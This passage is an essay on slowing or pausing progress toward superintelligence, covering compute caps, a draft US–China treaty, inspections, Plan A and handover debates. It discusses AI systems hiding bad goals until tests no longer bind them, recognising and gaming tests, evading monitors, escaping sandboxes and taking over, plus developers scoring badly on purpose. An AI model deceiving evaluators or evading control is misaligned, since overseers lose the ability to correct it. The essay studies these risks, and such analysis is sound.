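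Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also warns that scores are hard to compare between companies that use different training data, and that rivals and developers of open models may refuse the limit. The limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. OpenAI's test text is computer code, so a company could stay within the limit by leaving code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program afterwards.

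Negotiators would have to work quickly. OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems at a score of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects new abilities that nobody can name in advance to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the current pace, but would have taken nearly three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

### Would a pause speed up research?

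The LessWrong plan's author thinks that pausing large training runs would backfire. On this view, large runs are a symptom of progress, not its main cause, and today's language models are an inefficient route to AGI. Companies that couldn't train bigger models would use their researchers and chips to develop better algorithms instead. The first large run after the pause might then produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable than current ones.

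Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is roughly a hundredfold over two years. Suppose that algorithms contribute a factor of 3 each year and hardware the remaining 3.3, and that governments pause large runs for two years while companies go on buying chips and improving algorithms as before. When the pause ends, developers get the whole hundredfold increase at once, which puts them where they would have been without the pause. People have had two more years to prepare, but they have lost the chance to see the intermediate models and learn from them.

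The pause would bring superintelligence closer only if research sped up. If the displaced researchers doubled the yearly gain from algorithms to sixfold, the jump would be 36 × 11, or about 400-fold. Ordinary progress would take 2.6 years to produce the same jump, so the pause would have saved developers about seven months. If instead companies stopped buying chips they could not use, and the yearly gain from algorithms fell to twofold, the jump would be only fourfold and the pause would have delayed developers by about 17 months.

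Research might slow during a pause. Companies already have strong incentives to look for better algorithms, so a pause would add only the people and chips they now use for other work. Some commenters on the LessWrong plan also observed that many improvements found in small models disappear in large ones or do not add up when combined. Without large runs, researchers would not know which of their ideas worked. But AI now does part of this research, which is evidence against a slowdown. The Free Press Journal reports Pachocki's warning that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. Many automated researchers running small experiments might find such ideas during a pause.

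A regulator can also avoid the jump by reopening gradually. If algorithms had improved 243-fold, the new cap could start 243 times lower than the old one and rise from there. This works only if the regulator is still in charge when the pause ends. If the agreement collapses, everyone can use the accumulated chips and algorithms at once, and the world may be worse off than if it had never paused.

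Scher and colleagues conclude that a pause has to cover research as well as training. The LessWrong author rejects that option because research doesn't need much computing power and a complete ban would require controlling personal computers everywhere.

Someone who worries about an overhang might prefer to save the pause for a more dangerous moment. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives another answer in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Speaking for himself, he says that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security,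 governance and risk management to slow down later when it counts. On this view, a short slowdown would be enough if it lasted until governments could stop an unsafe superintelligence, even if nobody could build a safe one by then.

### A draft treaty

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. They published their draft in November 2025, and a shorter version appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). In their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that inspects data centres, tracks chips and limits research. The rules for a training run would depend on its size.

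| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, after seeing the code and data; only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

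The upper limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's starting cap, and lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. Many of them are free to download and can't be taken back, so people could keep using them. A slowdown therefore couldn't reduce the AI capabilities available to people below those of the best open model at the time the treaty took effect, and the longer governments wait, the more capable that model will be.

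Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitored range but would be too slow for a prohibited run to be practical. This limit would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same chips could match today's two-year run in 27 days.

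Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand hidden H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks, but that limit is deliberately far below the level they consider dangerous. The same chips would need 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. The low limit gives inspectors time to find violators, as long as algorithms do not improve much.

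New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The coalition would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility.

To stop algorithms from improving, governments would prohibit or control research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people, track their jobs, place auditors in high-risk organisations and reward whistleblowers. This might work for large projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring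 a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

Either the United States or China could loosen the treaty without breaking it, by refusing to lower a limit that better algorithms had made too generous. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and either country could veto that approval.

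A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision, and the other countries could act against it if it then worked towards superintelligence. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and a superpower would be even harder to punish. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

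They admit that neither government wanted such a treaty in mid-2025, so Appendix C describes six stages by which one might come about.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
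3. They negotiate limits and test methods of inspection.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to solve alignment and to prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path, not a recommendation. It includes the sequence's final step, which many advocates of a ban leave out. But nothing limits training until the fourth stage. If the first three stages took five years, companies would have five more years to train larger models, improve algorithms and acquire more chips, and the treaty would be much harder to verify by then.

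### Could inspectors tell an agent from a tool?

The draft's main inspection methods distinguish training a model from running one, and large training runs from small ones. With the algorithms of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. If inspectors fit a data centre with slow cables, its chips can run existing models but cannot easily train a large new one. Inspectors can also measure power consumption, or repeat a declared job to check that it produces the declared result.

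None of this distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. Both run existing models, and they may look the same on a power meter. The draft explicitly excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from the techniques it regulates, and scaffolding doesn't change them either. A company could therefore turn an old model into an agent without approval. To detect this, inspectors would have to read the model's output and the commands it issued, which would expose its users' business and private affairs. Scher and colleagues suggest regulating agents' interactions as their abilities develop, but only in one line of a separate list of things governments could do now, not in the treaty itself.

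Inspectors would have a better chance during training. For training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would see the code and data in advance and could approve only techniques on a list. If the list left out reinforcement learning on long tasks, developers could still train question-answering systems and narrow tools, but not new agents. Scher and colleagues designed the list to keep out new and more efficient methods, but the coalition could also use it this way. The list would not cover runs below 10²² operations, including modest further training of a downloaded model. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and use that the slow cables rely on, because much of its computation goes into the model's own attempts at a task, which look like ordinary use.

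The draft would therefore do more to prevent superintelligence than to restrain agents. One reply is that agents improved mainly because their underlying models did, so a freeze on training would stop them from becoming much more dangerous. That seems right for future agents, but the freeze would not restrain the agents that already exist.

Present agents have also made the draft dated. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive methods. OpenAI has since said, according to The Free Press Journal, that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A treaty signed now would need to deal with agents doing forbidden research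 inside permitted data centres, the kind of activity its inspectors would be worst at recognising.

### Slowing down alone

If a treaty is years away, a careful company or country might slow down on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate in the conference version that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. These figures measure how long the pausing side could wait before being overtaken. A longer pause would still delay the most advanced models, but developers who had refused to stop would take the lead.

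On these grounds, Anthropic dropped its own safety pledge in February 2026. Earlier versions of its safety policy had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, the company argued that the world should be able to temporarily slow development of the most powerful models, but that if one laboratory slowed down while others continued, the more careful developers would only fall behind. It wants international coordination, clear rules and a way to check that everyone complies. It also concedes that training runs are easier to hide than nuclear facilities, and that developers would be strongly tempted to continue in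 secret.

The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI, and it does not rule out every pause. A developer with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be ahead. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. But a company cannot, on its own, wait for a science of alignment that may take decades.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American government does not want a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That month he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early October that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would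 propose a system for warning of AI incidents jointly with China.

China's view of a pause is less clear. After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The US called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement, as The Express Tribune reported, called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks and incident warnings are in the first two stages of Scher and colleagues' appendix. They could build the habits that inspection requires, but they do not limit anyone's AI training.

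Opinion in the US Congress is more divided. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders has voiced similar alarm. But two members are far short of a majority, and any law would have to get past a president who opposes limits.

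Political support could also fade after a law had passed. If a pause prevented disasters, voters would notice only its drawbacks, and each year without an incident would make it look less necessary. Another breach like the one in July would renew support, but a slowdown that depended on regular scares could not be relied on to last twenty years.

### "An exhaustive surveillance state"

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks politicians now have room to act. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI. He used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies blocked them for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention".

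His pause would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold and voice models, and companies could keep selling access to their existing systems. They could also make those systems more reliable, fix jailbreaks and help repair critical infrastructure. This is close to the sequence's second step, building narrow tools, but does not quite match the first, slowing agents, because customers could still run today's agents.

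Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How far he is right depends on how long the ban has been in force. In the first year, inspectors would mostly watch large data centres, which few people own. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and few people would call that a surveillance state. It would be more intrusive for officials to track several thousand researchers from job to job, but most people would never deal with those officials.

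Once better algorithms let a dangerous run fit on a few chips, enforcement would have to reach into homes and small offices. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. This is their main reason for restricting research early. Their treaty would place a small number of researchers under close watch to avoid the need to monitor everyone.

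Scher and colleagues also argue that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to someone like Hodak if he thinks the danger is remote, because the powers to inspect and punish would exist from the treaty's first day. They suggest shared control, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards, which would have to last as long as the treaty.

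Governments could probably enforce a slowdown of two or three years by monitoring large data centres and new chips. That would not be enough for ControlAI's twenty-year slowdown, because if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would allow about 3.5 billion times as much effective compute by the end. To sustain a slowdown that long, governments would have to stop most progress in algorithms or extend surveillance to ordinary computers.

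## What would have to be true before approaching superintelligence?

The third step would bring back the agency that the first step restricts. Most people who want a superintelligence want it to run research programmes or defend against other AI, which requires an agent, although a superintelligence that only answers questions is conceivable. Suppose governments hold agents at their 2026 level for fifteen years while companies build narrow tools. Engineers would then have to judge whether a far stronger agent was safe, with excellent protein models but almost no experience of supervising any agent stronger than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

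Laboratories could maintain some practical experience by studying stronger agents in sealed facilities, but that would be a large exception to the first step, slowing AI agents. Without this research, any exit condition would rest mostly on theory.

### One attempt or many?

Engineers usually learn from failures. After a rocket explodes, they can find the faulty valve and fix it in the next rocket. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method fails once an AI system is able to take over from humanity, because nobody could try again after a failure. The first such system would have to be safe on the first attempt. Tests on weaker systems reveal less than they seem to, since a system that would lose a fight with its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. To see how a system behaves when it could take over, people would have to give it that chance and risk the takeover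 they fear.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that an agent which understands its situation may hide a bad goal until it no longer needs to. The worst failures could therefore become obvious only when it is too late to correct them.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system has goals its makers would reject. A test catches nine in ten such systems and wrongly fails one sound system in a hundred. If the system passes, the chance that it is bad falls to

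(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

Now suppose the system is clever enough to recognise the test, so the test catches only one bad system in ten. A pass then lowers the chance that the system is bad from 20 per cent to 18.5 per cent, so the developers learn almost nothing from it.

Replying to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there may be a critical attempt but says people can still learn from weaker systems before it. These systems can already cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how training produces such behaviour and which methods detect it. They can also deliberately train a model to deceive and see whether their tests catch it. If ability grows gradually, each new system will be only a little stronger than one people already understand, and the older systems can help check it.

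The July breach supports both of them. It did limited damage and led OpenAI to change its training and monitoring, but the company had missed warning signs for weeks. Mowshowitz observes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that people have often passed what they used to call red lines almost without a second thought. A warning is useful only if developers have time to act on it and are willing to. If a serious fault takes two years to understand and a noticeably stronger generation of models arrives every six months, four more generations will have arrived before developers have a remedy.

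Christiano's reply is a good argument for slow scaling but a poor one for the three-step strategy, because it depends on people working with a series of gradually stronger agents. A strict version of the first step, slowing agents, would remove that series and leave a single large jump at the end, which is the situation Yudkowsky fears most.

### Who would decide that it is safe?

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous development until it "can proceed without these risks". That phrase states a goal but gives no test for whether it has been met. Writers have suggested four kinds of test.

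| Exit condition | Who judges | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody needs to | Stockpile chips and wait |
| Technical evidence | Engineers and regulators | Train the system to pass, or choose easy tests |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | Researchers and voters | Choose which experts count; influence the public |
| More capable human overseers | Unclear | Enhance people who already want to go ahead |

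A date is the easiest condition to check but the least related to safety. ControlAI's twenty years would pass whether or not anyone had learned to control a superintelligence. A fixed date could help as a minimum, because developers could not hope to end the wait early with a quick result. If it were the only condition, every developer could plan to have its largest data centre ready by that date.

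Technical evidence bears directly on safety, but a great deal of it is needed. If a system shows no failures in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million with that confidence would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the system will meet later, and a superintelligence would itself create many of those. Tegmark's mathematical proofs would avoid the sampling problem, but they need a precise specification of what to prove. Tests are also less reliable for an AI system than for a jet engine, because the system may behave well in order to pass.

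The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until two conditions are met. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the decision. The second condition gives the public a say in a risk that everyone would bear. But "broad" is vague. If it means 90 per cent of researchers, just over one in ten could block superintelligence indefinitely. If it means 60 per cent, a company could go ahead while four in ten experts expected a catastrophe. Many of the experts who know most about the leading systems also work for the companies that would profit from superintelligence.

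Requiring public consent leaves open which public must consent. Majorities in the United States and China might approve while most of the world's people objected. AI could also influence the vote. Kokotajlo warns in 80,000 Hours that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it, and he wants governments to ban AI trained for extreme persuasion. Without such a ban, AI companies could use their own products to persuade the public to consent.

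Yudkowsky's plan relies on enhanced humans to judge what present-day humans cannot. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a commenter argued that if the distribution of human intelligence shifted up by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, the world would have options nobody can now imagine. One of the scenario's authors replied that such a shift is almost impossible within thirty years. The author also doubted that the world would be made safer by a small group of enhanced people, who might race to superintelligence and, being smarter, get there faster. An IQ test would not measure care or honesty, and ordinary people would have trouble checking the reasoning of anyone much more intelligent than themselves, which is a milder form of the problem they have with AI.

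### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before they begin frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written them for decades. For a training run, the developer might argue that the new model won't be able to escape its sandbox, or that monitors would catch it if it tried, and give evidence for each claim.

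Requiring an accepted safety case before each new generation of models would be a small-scale exit condition. It would give developers and regulators repeated practice, whereas the condition for superintelligence might be applied only once, after decades of waiting, by people with no experience of using it. Developers and regulators could compare the predictions in each safety case with what the model did, and a regulator would find out early whether it was able to refuse a powerful company.

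A case written before training describes a model that doesn't exist yet, so its evidence must come from smaller models and from the defences around the new one. Developers can extrapolate from that evidence over a small step, but it becomes less reliable as the step grows, which is another reason to take small steps. A company could also decide to train the model first and then write the case to justify it. Written claims at least give critics something specific to challenge, provided that someone outside the company reads them and has the power to reject the case. The conditions for ending OpenAI's September pause did not include an outside reviewer with that power.

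### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed account of how the third step might go. It describes each year up to 2040, when superintelligence arrives. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and puts the chance that governments will do anything like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

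In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the American election of 2028, and the new president offers China a deal. Each country regulates its own companies, and inspectors from both countries monitor the data centres. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

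The deal's main purpose is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Both governments cap AI ability and raise the cap together. They restrict research more than use. Kokotajlo suggests that an early measure in the United States might require companies to spend 80 per cent of their computing on customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. He complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when leaving those until last would be far better for the world. In the scenario, improvement comes mainly from larger training runs, and regulators try to hold back better algorithms, which are harder to control.

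Companies also have to publish nearly everything about their research, including how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private. The trained models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, also stay private because a leak would help secret projects and criminals, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Kokotajlo compares the effect to ingredient labels on food. If a company says its model is honest, outsiders can look at what the training rewarded. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would make it much easier to work out what the rules for alignment should be and to enforce them. Under this plan, rival companies, academics and anyone else able to read the research would be among those judging whether an exit condition had been met.

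Since nobody can keep a discovery secret, companies in several countries reach about the same level. The group wants this because it fears that whoever controls the only strong AI will control everything else. Its plan therefore includes restricting the most advanced developers while others catch up.

The last part of the plan deals with the overhang. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed after some years, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the other's newer chips. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's chips, or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Destroying the newer chips is meant to return both countries to roughly where they were before the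 deal.

### Expert-level AI as a workforce

In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capability when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, but they keep using it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Copies of it multiply until they outnumber people, economic output about doubles each year, and by 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a dividend from the AI economy.

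Plan A therefore differs from the sequence. It slows all frontier AI, not only agents, and has no period in which people use only narrow tools. Instead, it relies on a very large number of expert-level agents, working under guard, to solve alignment. The work has four stages.

1. *Control.* Several AI models from different companies watch everything an agent does. Other teams train AI to evade the monitors, and engineers repair whatever weaknesses they find. The agents may well have bad goals at this stage, so safety depends on containing them.
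2. *Ordinary science.* Researchers change the training and see how the agents change. They remove, for example, programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They also keep models reasoning in readable text, even if an unreadable alternative would be five times as efficient. The result is an agent that is honest in every situation anyone has managed to test.
3. *Automated research.* Vast numbers of these agents work on alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people.
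4. *Robust alignment.* The agents design a new kind of AI whose good conduct people can prove, or nearly prove. It may not be a neural network at all. Each generation then helps to design the next.

The second stage shows how a slowdown could help. A company in a race will probably use the unreadable method if it is five times as efficient, and will clean its training data only as much as time allows. Neither problem needs a scientific breakthrough to solve, and both would be easier to handle if rivals faced the same rules.

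The plan is weakest at the move from the second stage to the third. The agents seem honest, but nobody can be sure they will remain so in new situations, and they are about to do research that people will struggle to check. Kokotajlo reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail even sooner, when officials approve agents that only appear to be aligned. Control would still limit the damage, but it would not stop a subtle error in the research from reaching the systems the research was meant for.

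If alignment remains unsolved, the rule is to wait. Nobody has to build superintelligence in 2040, and the two governments can extend the pause for as long as they like. This is a real exit condition, and better than a date. But the group's reasons for not stopping AI altogether, which Alexander lists, also apply to an extension. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, as New START and the nuclear deal with Iran did, a secret project gets closer to success each year, and algorithms keep improving.

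The group's estimates show how strong the pressure would be. A comment under Mowshowitz's article, written on the modellers' behalf, puts the chance of a secret project reaching expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly weakened by then at about 50 per cent. If the deal faced the same risk in each later decade, it would have about a one in four chance of still working in 2050 and a one in eight chance in 2060. Officials who had an almost finished solution in 2040 would know this, and might reasonably prefer a 10 per cent risk from the AI to another decade of a failing deal. The rule would not stop them. Kokotajlo gives about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan.

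### "Selective Optimism" and other criticism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the group paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, published his remaining objections in the essay "Selective Optimism". He calls Plan A an optimistic forecast that leaves out both futures its authors consider unrealistic and futures they dislike, so readers cannot tell whether an event is included because it would be good or because it seemed unavoidable. His main example is the handover of important powers to AI in 2040, which comes two years after alignment becomes a science and one year after people begin to trust AI. Ngo thinks ordinary people could not understand and consent to such a change so quickly. He had advised the group to remove every date after the deal.

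*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Plan A's authors would also prefer a slower handover. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project responded to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates what the group hopes for from what it expects. Mowshowitz defends the dates, arguing that critics would have mocked a scenario without them. The supplement resolves Ngo's complaint about clarity for anyone who reads it, but it does less to address his worry that people will conclude from the title that even cautious experts want to hand over power by 2040.

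Ngo also objects to the emphasis on a race with China. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make both governments cautious, and he thinks constant talk of a race could help cause one. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in those terms, so a plan has to address that view. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo has moved somewhat towards Ngo's position. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing that progress would slow them too.

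Their third disagreement is about how fast AI will change the world. Ngo points out that its effects so far have lagged far behind its test results, and he suspects the gap will persist. Kokotajlo answers that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than he forecast, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, perhaps the most important one. If Ngo is right, control over AI might take ten to twenty years to become as important as control over an army is now, and a gradual approach might happen without a treaty.

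Others think Plan A is too permissive. One commenter predicted that people would lose control of millions of genius-level agents however carefully they watched them. Another thought open research would spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that nobody could take it back. The authors replied that such sudden leaps in efficiency have been rare, and that secrecy would hurt public understanding of the risks. They also expect companies to put less effort into algorithms they would have to give away. The commenter had a good answer: Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and many earlier advances were free to everyone.

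Critics of this kind often prefer a complete shutdown, which the group calls Plan S. The group has said this might be better. A shutdown would avoid a decade of bewildering social change, but it would produce far less progress on alignment to rely on if a later president restarted the race.

### Deterrence before cooperation

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different route in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), one that begins with threats. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would have a reason to stop it, because they would be at its mercy if it kept control of the system and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, go on to bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting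 stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

They want governments to make this stand-off stable by saying in advance what would provoke an attack and how they would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. Meanwhile, AI below the threshold would make countries richer and give them more to lose. If relations improved, countries might eventually agree to a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improved their successors under joint supervision. Participants would accept little risk and negotiate beforehand how to share the benefits.

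This is a version of the third step in which a rival country also judges whether the exit condition has been met. A country could not approve its own superintelligence alone, because a rival that disagreed could sabotage it. That is a stronger check than a company's review of its own safety case, since the rival gains nothing from being lenient. But the rival might be too strict and sabotage a safe project to stay competitive. Both countries might also miss the right moment to act, because AI research advances through many small improvements, and no single one clearly justifies an airstrike.

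Deterrence also does nothing to solve alignment. It stops people from going too fast, but somebody still has to work out how to proceed safely. Plan A gives that job to its expert-level agents and relies on destroying chips only if the deal breaks down. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with the threat of attack, in the hope that cooperation will follow. Countries that had spent years preparing to attack each other's data centres would know a lot about each other's AI programmes, but they might be unwilling to run one together.

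### Questions that experiments cannot settle

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks people might not be ready for superintelligence even if they solve the technical problem of building one that does what they ask. They would also need to know what to ask for. That depends on questions such as whether it is good to create a trillion happy digital minds, what would count as suffering in one, and how much people's present values should limit what their descendants may become. A superintelligence could act on a wrong answer across the whole world, perhaps permanently.

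In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai points out how poorly people understand their own ability to do philosophy. Engineers can test a bridge and mathematicians can check a proof, but there is no similar test for a theory of what matters. Developers therefore have little except human approval to train a philosophical AI on, and the AI might learn to produce arguments that people find convincing, whether or not they are correct. Dai has also warned that even an obedient AI could damage the values it is supposed to serve, by putting people into situations their moral instincts cannot cope with or by helping them manipulate one another.

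Dai also raises strategic questions, such as how people could avoid a destructive competition between many aligned AI systems with different owners. He thinks the pause should last until people have better answers, or at least a method of finding them that they have reason to trust. People would not need to settle everything first, which matters because philosophers have disagreed about ethics for well over two thousand years. It might be enough to avoid irreversible decisions and leave the rest for later. Plan A allows for some of this, with a period of research and debate about values before the handover. But expert-level AI would take a large part in that debate, and Dai worries that people could not tell its good philosophical arguments from its merely persuasive ones.

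Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) separates problems that company leaders and officials can understand from those that are obscure or hard to explain. Leaders and officials will hold a system back until the legible problems are solved. If researchers solve only those, leaders will see no further reason to wait, even though the illegible problems remain. A checklist of exit conditions that covered jailbreaks, sabotage and escape could therefore bring superintelligence forward without making it safe. Dai suggests making illegible problems easier to understand so that they can be added to the checklist.

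### Handing over control

In late 2026, people at the leading companies began to argue openly about whether the third step should end with AI in charge, an aim critics call "handoverism". Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied that he does not hold this view. He wrote that people have always claimed autocrats decide faster and better than democracies, and that even if that were true, it would not make autocracy legitimate. He thinks the same is true of government by AI. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejected the idea.

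Plan A includes a limited handover. Once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they put the systems in charge of what *Introducing Plan A* calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders continue to make policy, but if one of them tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI refuses. This is meant to remove the human dangers, such as war or a broken treaty, that make a long pause risky. If the AI then reports that a safe superintelligence will take until 2100, people can give it that long.

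The argument is coherent, but it means the hardest decision comes earlier. An AI that can veto a president's use of nuclear weapons already holds much of the power that people fear a superintelligence might seize. Mowshowitz notes that people would have no leverage after the handover, so whether they cooperated would no longer matter. The first-attempt argument therefore applies to the handover, which in the slower version of the plan happens several years or decades before anyone builds a superintelligence.

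Amodei separates government by AI from the automation of particular tasks. He is happy for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish. He is more cautious about letting it build its own successors, and Anthropic said in early November that it does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The distinction between government and automation is clear for a single task but harder to maintain over thousands. A minister might still sign every budget but always accept an AI system's advice on it, because that advice has always been better than the alternative. Power can pass to AI this way without anyone voting to hand it over and without any exit condition applying.

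Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed using aligned AI to monitor other AI systems, so that people keep control and no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. He thinks people will fail to keep control on the current path, because AI capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. His plan would need a limit on the rate of progress, and he has said he doesn't know a good way to set one.

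## Is the delay worth what it costs?

A slow approach to superintelligence would lead to more deaths even if it worked perfectly. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that sped up medicine might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long it makes sense to wait. Although his earlier work on instrumental goals supplied much of the argument for slowing agents, he now favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

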